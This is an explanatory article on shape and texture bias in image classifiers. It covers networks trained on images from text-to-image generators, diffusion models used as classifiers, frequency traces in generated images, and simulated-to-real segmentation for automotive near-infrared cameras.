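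No one seems to have repeated the test with a generator from 2025 or 2026. Sariyildiz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and generators have improved a great deal since. If newer models draw fur and scales more faithfully, classifiers trained on their images might have a lower shape bias, closer to that of networks trained on photographs. The low score with caption prompts is weak evidence for this.

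Fan and colleagues' sketch results suggest that the choice of generator matters. They trained ViT-B networks on 8 million images from each of three generators, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Muse, all prompted with captions. Accuracy on sketches was 35.6% with Muse, 30.9% with Stable Diffusion and 27.3% with Imagen. The order was reversed on new photographs, with 58.7% for Imagen, 54.2% for Stable Diffusion and 51.0% for Muse. The networks' shape biases might also differ, but Singh and colleagues tested only networks trained on Stable Diffusion images.

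Accuracy also depends on the generator's guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. A high scale makes pictures of the same class look more alike. With class-name prompts and 1.3 million training images, raising the scale from 2 to 7.5, a common default, cut a ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 47.8% to 31.2%. With 16 million images, the same change cut accuracy on sketches from 31.4% to 18.0%. Singh and colleagues did not vary the guidance scale, so its effect on shape bias is unknown.

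## Image generators used as classifiers

Stable Diffusion can also classify images itself, without a student network. Jaini and colleagues measured its shape bias in this role at 93%, close to the human average of 96%. This figure describes how the generator responds to test images. Separate networks trained on its images, such as those Singh and colleagues tested, could behave quite differently.

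### Classification by reconstruction

A generative classifier estimates how probable the picture is given each class and chooses the class with the highest estimate, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates how probable each class is given the picture. By Bayes' rule, the two methods would choose the same class if every class were equally likely beforehand and both estimates were exact.

A diffusion model can't compute these probabilities exactly, so researchers use its reconstruction error as a stand-in. For a picture with the outline of a dog and the texture of clocks, the procedure is:

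1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Give the noisy copy to the diffusion model with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog" and let it reconstruct the original. Do the same for "clock" and each of the other classes.
3. Measure the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original picture.
4. Repeat with new noise of varying strength, and take a weighted average of the errors for each class.
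5. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

In symbols, the chosen class is the y that minimises

average over t and noise of w(t) × ‖x − x̂(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the test picture, x_t is its noisy copy and x̂ is the reconstruction under the prompt for class y. The noise level t runs from 0 to 1, and the weight w(t) is exp(−7t), so an error at t = 0.1 counts about 16 times as much as an equal error at t = 0.5.

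Clark and Jaini introduced the method in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023). They tested every class on the same noisy copies of the image, so that the errors differed only because of the prompts, and dropped a class once a statistical test showed that it was unlikely to be chosen. These steps cut the computation by a factor of up to 1,000, but the method still needed tens of reconstructions per class, too many for practical use.

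Jaini and colleagues applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen, both diffusion models. They also tested Google's Parti, which builds a picture piece by piece and gives the picture's probability directly, without adding noise. A fourth generator, Muse, failed as a classifier because when it couldn't draw the object in the prompt, it returned something close to the original picture, which gave wrong classes a low error.

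### Scores of the three generators

The table shows shape bias on the cue-conflict images and average accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred, noisy or rotated photographs. People's average accuracy on these sets is 0.72.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 |
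| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 0.55 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 0.43 |

Clark and Jaini found that Imagen made fewer than half as many errors as CLIP on the cue-conflict images, where the shape counts as the correct answer.

The two CLIP rows show that the prompt also affects shape bias. CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher with the single prompt per class that the generators received than with its usual 80. When both models use the same prompt, Stable Diffusion's lead over CLIP shrinks from 36 points to 13.

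### Diffusion noise as an explanation

Jaini and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions usually lacked texture. They proposed that denoising pushes a model towards coarse structure, because noise hides fine detail before outlines. Among the models they compared, those that did better on blurred pictures tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation of 0.59).

To test the idea, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with diffusion-style noise:

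noisy picture = a × picture + √(1 − a²) × random noise

Each training picture received a different amount of noise, set by a value *a* drawn at random between 0 and 1, so some pictures stayed almost clean and others nearly disappeared. Shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test pictures also had noise.

The 57% result is more informative because accuracy on the altered pictures stayed level (0.57 against 0.56). But longer training could also explain it. The noise made the task harder, so the researchers trained for 300 passes through ImageNet instead of 90, and Hermann and colleagues had found that longer training alone raises shape bias. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 for 300 passes would show how much the noise itself contributed.

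The 78% figure is harder to interpret. Noise on the test images hides some of their texture, so the network had less texture to use, and its accuracy fell to 0.43.

Noise can't fully explain the generators' results either, since Parti scored 92% without it. The weighting also fits this explanation poorly, because w(t) favours lightly noised copies, which keep much of their texture.

### Blur as a rival explanation

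Wolff and colleagues traced Imagen's score to the shrinking of its input images. The cue-conflict images are 224 pixels wide, but Imagen's base model works at 64 × 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture that far removes most of its fine detail. When they shrank the test images to 64 × 64, enlarged them again and gave them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which is not a generator, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. A 2.5-pixel blur raised it to 96%, while its accuracy on altered pictures fell from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. A 3-pixel blur gave an ordinary ResNet-101 a shape bias of 80% with no retraining, slightly above the 78% that Jaini and colleagues reached by training and testing with noise.

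This is strong evidence that removing fine detail is enough to produce a near-human score. Imagen's score of 99% therefore partly reflects the pictures it received, much as masking the background changed the scores of ordinary networks. The argument is harder to apply to Parti, which received the images at 256 × 256 pixels, and Stable Diffusion, which received them at 512 × 512, because neither lost detail through shrinking. Stable Diffusion compresses each picture before working on it, which might discard some texture, but nobody appears to have tested whether this affects its cue-conflict score.

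### Generative training with the same network and data

The generators differ from ordinary classifiers in size, training pictures and architecture, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of learning to generate. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held those factors fixed. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network produces both class probabilities and an estimate of how probable the picture is. A setting α determines the mixture:

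objective = α × scaled generative term + (1 − α) × classification term

The training setting α ranges from 0, where the network learns only to classify, to 1, where it learns only to model pictures. The researchers trained 11 networks across this range on ImageNet. Shape bias rose steadily with α, and the best mixed networks came close to 70%, far above a ResNet-50. They left out α = 1 because the score is unreliable for a network that has never learned to classify.

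Because these networks also worked on compressed pictures, the researchers tested the compression step alone as a baseline. It did worse than the mixed networks on the ImageNet-based comparisons with people. Learning to model whole pictures therefore seems to increase the use of shape, even without a large model or extra data. The scores were still more than 20 points below those of the text-to-image generators.

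Researchers have also tested whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, which are cues that usually match the label but aren't part of the object. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion classifiers and ordinary networks from scratch on the same data. In one data set, Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. On the group with the lowest accuracy, the diffusion classifier got 79.4% right, compared with 32.2% for a normally trained network. They argue that an ordinary network stops learning from a picture once a shortcut gives the right answer, while a generative one must still account for everything else in the picture.

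This supports generative classifiers in general, but it doesn't predict that they will favour shape. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, Li and colleagues found that the generative method favours whichever feature varies least within a class. When they made the true feature less consistent, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one. Fur is a very consistent sign of a cat, so a generative classifier would probably rely on it. Li and colleagues also point out that the earlier shape-bias scores may come from extra training data or from diffusion itself.

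### Results with newer generators

Jaini and colleagues tested three text-to-image generators, all from 2022, and no one appears to have published a cue-conflict score for a newer one. It is therefore unknown whether newer generators also score in the 92% to 99% range. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer generators as classifiers on other tasks, and their results give some reason to doubt that they do.

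A better image generator can be a worse classifier. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 39% on tasks about objects, attributes, positions and counting, while earlier versions scored 43%. It did well on pictures it had generated and much worse on pictures from other models. It was also unusually sensitive to the choice of noise levels, and tuning their weights on 5% of the target data recovered much of the lost accuracy. A cue-conflict score for this model might therefore include many misses and could change with the weighting.

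Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, changed the backgrounds of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and kept the objects unchanged. When the new background had a conflicting texture, Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4%, while an OpenCLIP model's fell only from 97.5% to 90.1%. Stable Diffusion 3's fell from 42.1% to 26.7%. The researchers attribute the diffusion models' drops to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh the object.

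That fits poorly with the 93% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, since a cue-conflict image also has misleading texture throughout its background. Unlike Jaini and colleagues, Fathi and colleagues weighted all noise levels equally in this test, which may explain some of the difference.

In the same study, Stable Diffusion 2 correctly named the material or texture of a single object in 36.6% of cases, compared with 64.4% for OpenCLIP. For shape, Stable Diffusion 2 was correct in 81.2% of cases and OpenCLIP in 98.0%. A generator might therefore score high on shape bias partly because it recognises textures poorly. This evidence is weak, though, because the tests used only the heaviest noise, which would hide texture anyway.

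Generators trained only on ImageNet allow a fairer comparison. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) tests several of them against DINOv2, which does not generate images. All the models in the table are of similar size.

| Model | How it builds a picture | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAR | Piece by piece, in any order | 81.3% | 45.9% |
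| DiT | By removing noise | 77.2% | 36.7% |
| VAR | From coarse to fine | 63.0% | 15.3% |
| DINOv2 | Does not build pictures | 82.7% | 35.4% |

VAR was by far the worst on sketches, which suggests that drawing the coarse structure first does not lead to a reliance on shape. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) also found, in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, that VAR lacked the robustness to unfamiliar pictures that others had reported for diffusion classifiers.

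The scoring procedure also mattered. RandAR's result comes from averaging over 20 random orders of the image pieces. In a smaller version of the model, averaging raised accuracy on sketches from 28.9% with a single order to 40.9%. Robustness seems to depend on both the type of generator and the scoring procedure, and shape bias may too.

### Whether a generator passes its bias to a student

Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93% when used as a classifier, while a ViT-B trained on 16 million of its images scored between 45% and 69%, depending on the prompts. The two scores come from different procedures, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much shape bias is lost in training on generated images.

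The generator classifies a picture by comparing reconstructions of a noisy version, while the student classifies the clean picture in one pass. If the generator's high score comes from the noise or the scoring rule, there is no reason for the generated images to reflect it. The generator also received one prompt per class at test time, whereas the students' prompts were used to generate their training pictures. CLIP's two scores show how much changing the prompts alone can change the result.

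Classification also uses only some of the parts of a generator that produce an image. Jaini and colleagues used only Imagen's 64 × 64 base model, without the two models that enlarge its pictures and fill in the detail. Stable Diffusion classifies using compressed pictures, without the decoder that turns them into pixels. A student model learns from the finished image, where a cat's fur is sharp and predicts the label, even if the generator relied little on fur when it classified.

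A clean experiment would vary only the generator's shape bias. The networks of Chang Ortega and colleagues offer a way to do this, because α changes their shape bias while the architecture and training photographs stay fixed. A researcher could generate the same number of labelled pictures from each network whose pictures are good enough, train an identical student on each set, and train one more on the original photographs. The researcher would then run the cue-conflict test on every generator and student at the same resolution, with the same 16 classes, and report the misses. If the students' shape bias rose with that of their generators, and differences in picture quality did not explain the rise, the bias would have passed to the students through the pictures.

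The bias could also pass to the students through the generator's labels. A researcher could test this by training another group of students on real photographs that each generator had labelled. No one appears to have published either experiment.

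## Texture and structure in the images of thirteen generators

A network trained on generated images can learn real shapes and textures only to the extent that the generator reproduces them. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 by training classifiers on images from each model and testing them on real photographs. When the prompts contained only class names, newer generators tended to produce worse training images. The generators drew the structure of objects fairly well, but texture was the weak point throughout.

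### How the comparison worked

The generators include Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Sana, Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Lumina 2.0 and Qwen-Image. Some are distilled models, trained to imitate a slower generator in far fewer steps. The researchers used four denoising steps for the distilled models and 50 for the others, with a low guidance scale of 2 to keep the images varied.

Each generator produced 100,000 images, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Most output 512 × 512 pixels, and the researchers resized all the images to 256 × 256. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each set for 80 epochs, trained another on real photographs of the same classes as a baseline, and tested all the models on 50 new photographs per class.

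Each prompt was either the class name alone or the class name with a description of two or three sentences, which the language model GPT-4.1-nano wrote from a real photograph in the training set. These descriptions are a best case, since a developer who needs generated images usually has no such photographs.

### Why newer generators gave worse training images

When the prompts were class names alone, accuracy on real photographs fell as the generators got newer. It also fell as they got better at following prompts, as measured by GenEval and CLIPScore. GenEval checks whether a picture has the objects, colours, positions and counts specified in the prompt, and CLIPScore uses a CLIP model to rate how well the picture matches the prompt.

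One explanation is that the newer generators produce less varied images, which often show the object sharp and centred against a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this with two quantities, density and coverage. Both use a small neighbourhood around each real image, in a space where similar images lie close together. Density counts how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. For example, if ten out of 100 photographs of tabby cats are centred portraits and a generator produces only centred portraits, its images cluster around those ten photographs, so density is high and coverage is only about 10%.

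Classifiers did better when their training images had low density and high coverage. Many of the generators that gave poor training images had high density, while SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both measures, which suggests their images had drifted away from real photographs. Prompting with captions instead of class names raised coverage and accuracy, especially for the generators that did badly with class names. Caption variety mattered too. When the researchers used 100 captions per class and generated five images from each, the generators that had gained most from captions benefited less from a larger training set.

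Release date is a crude explanation for the decline, because newer models also differ in guidance and distillation. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) separated some of these factors by training a small add-on for distilled generators. The add-on changes only the first denoising step, so that the picture starts out as it would in the slower model without extra guidance. The table shows how accurately ResNet-50 networks trained on the resulting images classify real photographs. The training sets had 500 images per class for 200 classes and 1,281 per class for the full ImageNet.

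| Generator | 200 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo, distilled | 19.8% | 12.7% |
| SD-Turbo, first step changed | 41.3% | 32.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, the slower model | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein, distilled | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein, first step changed | 48.6% | 34.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein, the slower model | 48.1% | 37.2% |

Accuracy differed by 26 to 31 points between the distilled and slower versions of the same generator. Of the two slower models, the newer FLUX.2-klein scored two points higher on 200 classes and seven points lower on 1,000. Part of the decline that Adamkiewicz and colleagues saw may therefore come from the distilled models in their sample, although their low guidance scale should have limited the effect of guidance.

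*Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* reports that fine detail appears mainly in the last denoising steps, which the add-on of Bartkowiak and colleagues does not change. Most of the add-on's gain therefore probably came from more varied layouts rather than from better textures such as fur or scales. Bad texture can't be the whole reason some generators give poor training images.

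Newer generators can still be better for some purposes. *CheXGenBench* (2025) tested generated chest X-rays as extra training data for a model that writes radiology reports. Adding 20,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 50,000 real X-rays lowered the model's word overlap with the reference reports from 27.3 to 24.5. Adding images from Sana, a newer generator, raised it to 32.8. The generated images only supplemented real ones, which could have supplied whatever the generated ones lacked.

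### The depth-map and patch probes

To find out which part of the images was at fault, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained networks that could see only structure or only texture.

To study structure, they ran every picture through Depth Anything V2, a program that estimates how far each point in a scene is from the camera. The result is a grey map in which a cat stands out from the sofa behind it but has no fur or colour. They trained a ResNet-50 on depth maps of generated images and tested it on depth maps of photographs. To study texture, they trained a BagNet, the network based on 9 × 9 patches that Geirhos and colleagues had used to check for local cues.

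In both cases the researchers measured the gap between a network trained on generated images and one trained on photographs, testing each on photographs. If the generated textures cause the gap, it should shrink on depth maps, which remove texture, and grow on patches, which contain little else.

Two further tests split the images by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark, and a high-pass filter keeps fine detail.

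The paper's text gives the filter cut-offs the wrong way round, describing the high-pass images as retaining frequencies up to 0.2 of the maximum and the low-pass images as retaining those above 0.8. The maximum is the Nyquist frequency, at which a pattern alternates with every pixel. If the names were swapped by mistake, the low-pass images kept only the lowest fifth of frequencies and the high-pass images only the highest fifth. If "retain" should be "remove", the low-pass images lost only the highest fifth and the high-pass images only the lowest fifth, so the two sets overlapped a good deal. In that case, it is unsurprising that the low-pass results stayed close to those for complete images.

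The results of the four tests appear as a plot and a description, without exact values, so only their direction is clear.

| What the network saw | Gap to training on photographs | Effect of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Depth maps | Smaller than for complete images | Clear improvement |
| 9 × 9 patches | Larger than for complete images | Hardly any |
| Low frequencies | Close to that for complete images | Clear improvement |
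| High frequencies | Larger than for complete images | Little |

For every generator and both kinds of prompt, the gap was smaller for depth maps than for patches. Captions can describe where a cat is and what is behind it, but they give little detail about how individual hairs should look, which may be why they improved structure but hardly changed texture. Generators whose images produced better classifiers overall also did better on both probes, so structure still matters.

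Comparing patches with depth maps may make structure look better and texture look worse than they are, for two reasons. Patches contain colour and depth maps do not, so a generator whose images are all slightly glossy or oversaturated would show a larger gap on patches even if its surface patterns were perfect. The depth program might also hide a generator's mistakes in outline, because it estimates a plausible depth for any image.

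### Traces in the frequency spectrum

Other researchers found problems with fine detail in generated images well before these probes, mostly while looking for ways to detect fakes. In photographs, power falls roughly in proportion to 1/f² as the spatial frequency f rises. Generated images often depart from this curve.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, traced the departure in GANs to the way they enlarge a picture. A GAN starts from a small grid of numbers and doubles its size several times. One common method inserts zeros between the existing values and then applies a small filter. For a row of N values with frequency spectrum â, the spectrum of the row with zeros inserted is

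â_up(k) = â(k mod N), for k = 0 to 2N − 1

The original spectrum therefore appears twice, and the copy lands among high frequencies that the small picture never had. An even row such as 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the finest stripe a row of pixels can hold. The filter that follows should smooth the stripe away, but the usual 3 × 3 filter is too small to do this fully. The other common method fills the gaps with averages of their neighbours, which creates no false stripes but weakens real fine detail. A GAN's pictures can thus have too much or too little high-frequency detail, depending on how it enlarges them. These traces were regular enough that a simple classifier could separate generated faces from real ones with up to 100% accuracy on public test sets.

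Diffusion models leave similar traces. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, took 1,000 images from each of a range of generators, removed the visible content with a denoising filter and averaged what was left. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed picture and enlarge it at the end. The spectrum had peaks at multiples of 1/4 when the enlargement was fourfold, and at multiples of 1/8 when it was eightfold. Some traces came from the training pictures. A model trained on JPEG photographs of bedrooms reproduced the JPEG compression pattern in its own images.

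Sharpening, blurring, resizing or compressing the images could hide these patterns. Shrinking a picture from 512 to 256 pixels, as was done for the probes, should remove the upper half of its frequencies, along with any peaks there. The texture gap that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found remained after this step, so it probably involves more than leftover grid patterns.

It is less clear whether diffusion images have too much fine detail or too little. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite Corvi and colleagues as evidence of a shift towards high frequencies, but Corvi and colleagues also found that photographs generally had more content at intermediate frequencies than generated images. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes diffusion images as smoother than photographs, with a difference that is larger at higher frequencies and smaller when the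 generator takes more steps. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), images from Stable Diffusion had more power than real ones across the whole spectrum, but this may be because the two sets of images showed different things.

Newer generators have reduced these problems without removing them. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that the autoencoder, the part of a latent diffusion model that compresses a picture and expands it again, distorted pictures more when they had more high-frequency detail. The correlation was 0.94 for both SDXL and FLUX.1. But FLUX.1, which stores 16 numbers per compressed position where Stable Diffusion stores four, had less distortion (1.63 against 2.41). *Order within Chaos* (2026) argues that the denoising stage then loses further fine variation, but it assumes this and does not measure it. *Qwen-Image-HD*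 (November 2026) still shows repetitive stripes in pictures from a generator fine-tuned in the ordinary way for 4K resolution. A method that builds the picture block by block made the stripes less pronounced.

Visible or measurable flaws in training images do not always harm a classifier. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) trains classifiers on real photographs with generator artefacts added at increasing strength. Artefacts of any strength lowered accuracy at telling aircraft models apart, but accuracy on ImageNet classes held up until the artefacts were fairly strong. Even with strong artefacts, the aircraft photographs were better training material than fully generated images, because they kept details such as the correct arrangement of engines. For broad classes like ImageNet's, the content of generated images may therefore matter more than flaws in their fine detail.

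### Two opposite predictions

If a generator draws outlines well and textures badly, a classifier trained on its images might learn to rely on shape because shape is the better cue. Singh and colleagues suggested something like this for their Stable Diffusion images.

The opposite prediction is just as reasonable. If the generator draws the same wrong fur on every tabby, the fur still predicts the label, so the network may learn to rely on a texture that no real cat has.

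The probes can't distinguish between the two, because they measure how useful each cue is, not which one a network relies on when both are available. A network that sees only patches has to use texture, and one that sees only depth maps has to use structure. For example, one generator might give every tabby the same unnaturally smooth stripes, while another gives each tabby a different random pattern. A patch network trained on either would fail on real fur, so both generators would show a large texture gap. But a network trained on the complete images would probably learn the smooth stripes from the first generator and outlines from the second.

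The gap between the baseline network, trained on photographs, and the networks trained on generated images was larger for complete images than for depth maps. This does not by itself show that those networks used texture, because the baseline gains from real texture, which widens the gap for complete images whether or not the other networks use it.

A simple and more useful test would be to have the patch network classify new images from the generator it was trained on. If it classified those accurately but did poorly on photographs, that would mean the generator's textures are consistent but wrong. Poor accuracy on both would mean the textures vary too much to identify the class. Adamkiewicz and colleagues chose which version of each network to test by its loss on held-out generated images, so they must have computed something close to this, but their published comparison uses accuracy on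 photographs.

The indirect evidence slightly favours the view that generators produce consistent but wrong textures, at least for class-name prompts. High density with low coverage means that a generator's pictures of a class resemble one another, and their textures probably do too. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, also found that images from recent generators differ systematically from photographs. They captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears and had FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0 redraw them, though HunyuanImage 3.0 redrew only 1,000. A network could tell the redrawn images from the photographs almost perfectly.

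To construct a worst case, they then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with wrong ones. Its error rate was 99.25% on photographs and at most 0.5% on generated images. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, but its existence shows that a network can have a low error on generated images and still have learned something useless for photographs. In 90 networks that Odunlami and colleagues trained normally on generated images, the errors on generated and real images rose and fell together, most closely for Qwen-Image (r² = 0.92). Most of what these networks learned must therefore have carried over, which is evidence against the extreme version of the second prediction, in which a classifier relies entirely on textures that don't exist.

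The value of generated texture can vary from picture to picture, even within the output of one generator. In *Task-Conditioned Detail Allocation for Synthetic Segmentation Data*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make new versions of photographs of camouflaged animals. They blurred each new picture and recorded where a reference network, trained on real images, lost its evidence for the animal. If the loss fell inside the animal's outline, the fine detail there had correctly indicated the animal. Adding all the usable generated pictures to the real training set barely changed the score for finding the animals (0.804, against 0.806 with real images only). Adding only those whose detail lined up best with the animal raised it to 0.817. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a second network showed the same pattern.

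### The cue-conflict test that is missing

No one appears to have published a cue-conflict test of classifiers trained on images from Flux, Qwen-Image or the other newer generators. The thirteen sets of Adamkiewicz and colleagues would be a good starting point, because the network and the number of images are the same for all of them. Their 200 classes include no bicycle, airplane, oven or knife, and no clock except a stopwatch, so a tester would have to drop several of the test's 16 classes or generate more images.

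Even then, the ordinary test might not separate the two predictions. Its textures come from real photographs, and a network that relied on the generator's version of elephant skin might not recognise real elephant skin. A tester could therefore make a second set of conflict images with textures taken from the generator's pictures. A network that follows shape on both sets has learned to prefer shape, while one that follows shape on the real textures but texture on the generated ones still has a texture bias, tied to textures that real objects don't have.

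## Road and car-interior segmentation trained on simulated images

Cars increasingly use semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a camera image, for example as road, vehicle or seat belt. Labelling real images by hand is slow, so developers also train on simulated ones, where the rendering program can label each pixel automatically. Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* that networks trained only on simulated images rely too much on texture. Their scores clearly support this in three of six comparisons, but in two others the networks trained on simulated images had the higher shape score.

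### The images and the networks

The real images were taken in near-infrared light, which is just outside the visible range. A near-infrared camera can film a driver in the dark using lamps whose light the driver barely sees. Since July 2024, the EU has required new vehicles to warn drowsy or distracted drivers, which makes cameras inside the car more important.

For car interiors, Stillger and colleagues trained networks on 3,501 simulated or 924 real images and tested them on 227 other real images. These data are proprietary and have 14 classes, including seat parts, seat belts, faces and glasses. For streets, the simulated images are 2,960 frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA5). The real images come from RANUS, a set of matching colour and near-infrared photographs taken in Seoul, with 2,796 for training and 976 for testing. Both street sets use the same eight classes. The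 game frames are in colour and the test photographs are near-infrared, so for networks trained on GTA5, the test images differed in camera type as well as in being real.

DeepLabV3+ is a convolutional network built on ResNet-50, SegFormer is a transformer, and Mask2Former is a larger transformer. All three started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, so none learned only from simulated images.

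The measure of accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that the network, the true labels or both assign to that class. If 100 pixels show a seat belt and the network labels 80 pixels as seat belt, 60 of them correctly, the score for that class is 60/120, or 50%. The mIoU is the average score over all classes.

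### The cue-decomposition score

A cue-conflict image has one shape label and one texture label, which doesn't suit a street scene full of different objects. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, instead test a network on two altered versions of each image:

- **Texture smoothed.** A program spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, in thousands of small steps. Surfaces become flat while outlines stay visible.
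- **Shape shuffled.** A program divides the image into irregular cells around randomly chosen points, called Voronoi cells, and fills each with a piece from a random place in the same image. The true labels move with the pieces. Stillger and colleagues used 128 cells.

The score combines the network's accuracy on the smoothed images, Q_S, with its accuracy on the shuffled images, Q_T:

cue-decomposition score = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

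Here s and t are the averages of Q_S and Q_T over all the models in the comparison. Without them, the score would mostly reflect which kind of altered image is easier. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the network does relatively better with shape.

Because each accuracy is divided by its average across the models compared (s for smoothed images, t for shuffled ones), a score of 0.5 means only that a network's balance between the two accuracies is typical of those models. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) used averages of 25.99 for s and 36.43 for t, from 22 networks tested on Cityscapes, a set of German street photographs. Their DeepLabV3+ scored 19.9 on smoothed images and 29.8 on shuffled ones, which gives 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.82), or 0.48. The street scores of Stillger and colleagues imply that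 their s was almost five times their t, which would give the same DeepLabV3+ accuracies a score of about 0.12.

Rearranging the formula shows which comparisons are safe:

score / (1 − score) = (Q_S / Q_T) × (t / s)

Changing the set of models changes t/s, which raises or lowers every score without changing their order. A network trained on real images can therefore be compared with one trained on simulated images if both scores use the same averages. Interior scores can't safely be compared with street scores, and a score below 0.5 doesn't by itself show that a network is texture-biased.

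Heinert and colleagues compared their score with the cue-conflict test on 43 image classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.905. But they chose this way of shuffling after trying several, and the others agreed much less well with the cue-conflict test, with correlations of 0.27 for square tiles and −0.30 for diamond-shaped ones. Accuracy on the smoothed images alone gave 0.925, so the texture half of the score did not improve the agreement. Like the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues, the score measures how well a network performs without one cue, not which cue it follows when they conflict.

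### Real and simulated training compared

The table shows the cue-decomposition scores on real images, followed by the two accuracies they are based on. In the last two columns, the first number is for training on real images and the second is for training on simulated images.

| Network | Score, real training | Score, simulated training | Accuracy, texture smoothed | Accuracy, shape shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
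| Interiors, DeepLabV3+ | 0.620 | 0.296 | 34.9, 6.8 | 8.4, 6.3 |
| Interiors, SegFormer | 0.489 | 0.394 | 40.1, 14.1 | 16.4, 8.5 |
| Interiors, Mask2Former | 0.410 | 0.399 | 44.2, 21.1 | 25.0, 12.5 |
| Streets, DeepLabV3+ | 0.371 | 0.430 | 21.1, 11.6 | 7.6, 3.2 |
| Streets, SegFormer | 0.431 | 0.301 | 30.1, 12.7 | 8.4, 6.2 |
| Streets, Mask2Former | 0.537 | 0.601 | 46.2, 20.2 | 8.4, 2.8 |

Training on simulated images clearly lowered DeepLabV3+'s score on car interiors and SegFormer's scores on both interiors and street scenes. Mask2Former's interior score hardly changed, and DeepLabV3+ and Mask2Former both scored higher on street scenes.

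In all six pairs, the network trained on simulated images did worse on both the smoothed and the shuffled images, so none of these networks became better at using texture. DeepLabV3+ had a low interior score because it lost four fifths of its accuracy on smoothed images but only a quarter on shuffled ones.

The higher street scores of DeepLabV3+ and Mask2Former came from very low accuracy on shuffled images, where their mIoUs were 3.2 and 2.8. Vegetation covers about 34% of the real street images, so a program that labelled every pixel "vegetation" would score about 4 (34 divided by eight classes). Almost nothing the two networks had learned about texture worked on near-infrared photographs. Stillger and colleagues give a similar explanation, that textures learned from the colour frames did not transfer.

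These networks may still depend heavily on the game's textures. Stillger and colleagues measured the score only on real images, so it can't show whether they do. Testing the networks on shuffled GTA5 frames would be a simple check.

The change of camera explains part of the problem. When Stillger and colleagues tested the simulated-trained networks on the colour photographs from RANUS, accuracy was 15.9 points higher for DeepLabV3+, 11.4 for SegFormer and 2.3 for Mask2Former. The small difference for Mask2Former suggests that colour was not the main reason it did so badly on the shuffled images.

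### Re-texturing the simulated images

*Effective Use of Synthetic Data for Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2018) attributed much of the difference between simulated and real streets to texture. A classifier trained on textured cut-outs of simulated objects correctly classified 94.2% of simulated objects and 83.7% of real ones, a larger drop than with plain silhouettes. This suggests keeping the simulator's geometry and replacing its surface textures.

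Stillger and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on a few dozen real near-infrared images (65 for streets), then used it to redraw the simulated images in that style. The outlines of the labelled regions guided the redrawing so that the labels would still fit. For streets, estimates of depth and surface direction also guided it. The model redrew the street images almost completely and the interior images more lightly.

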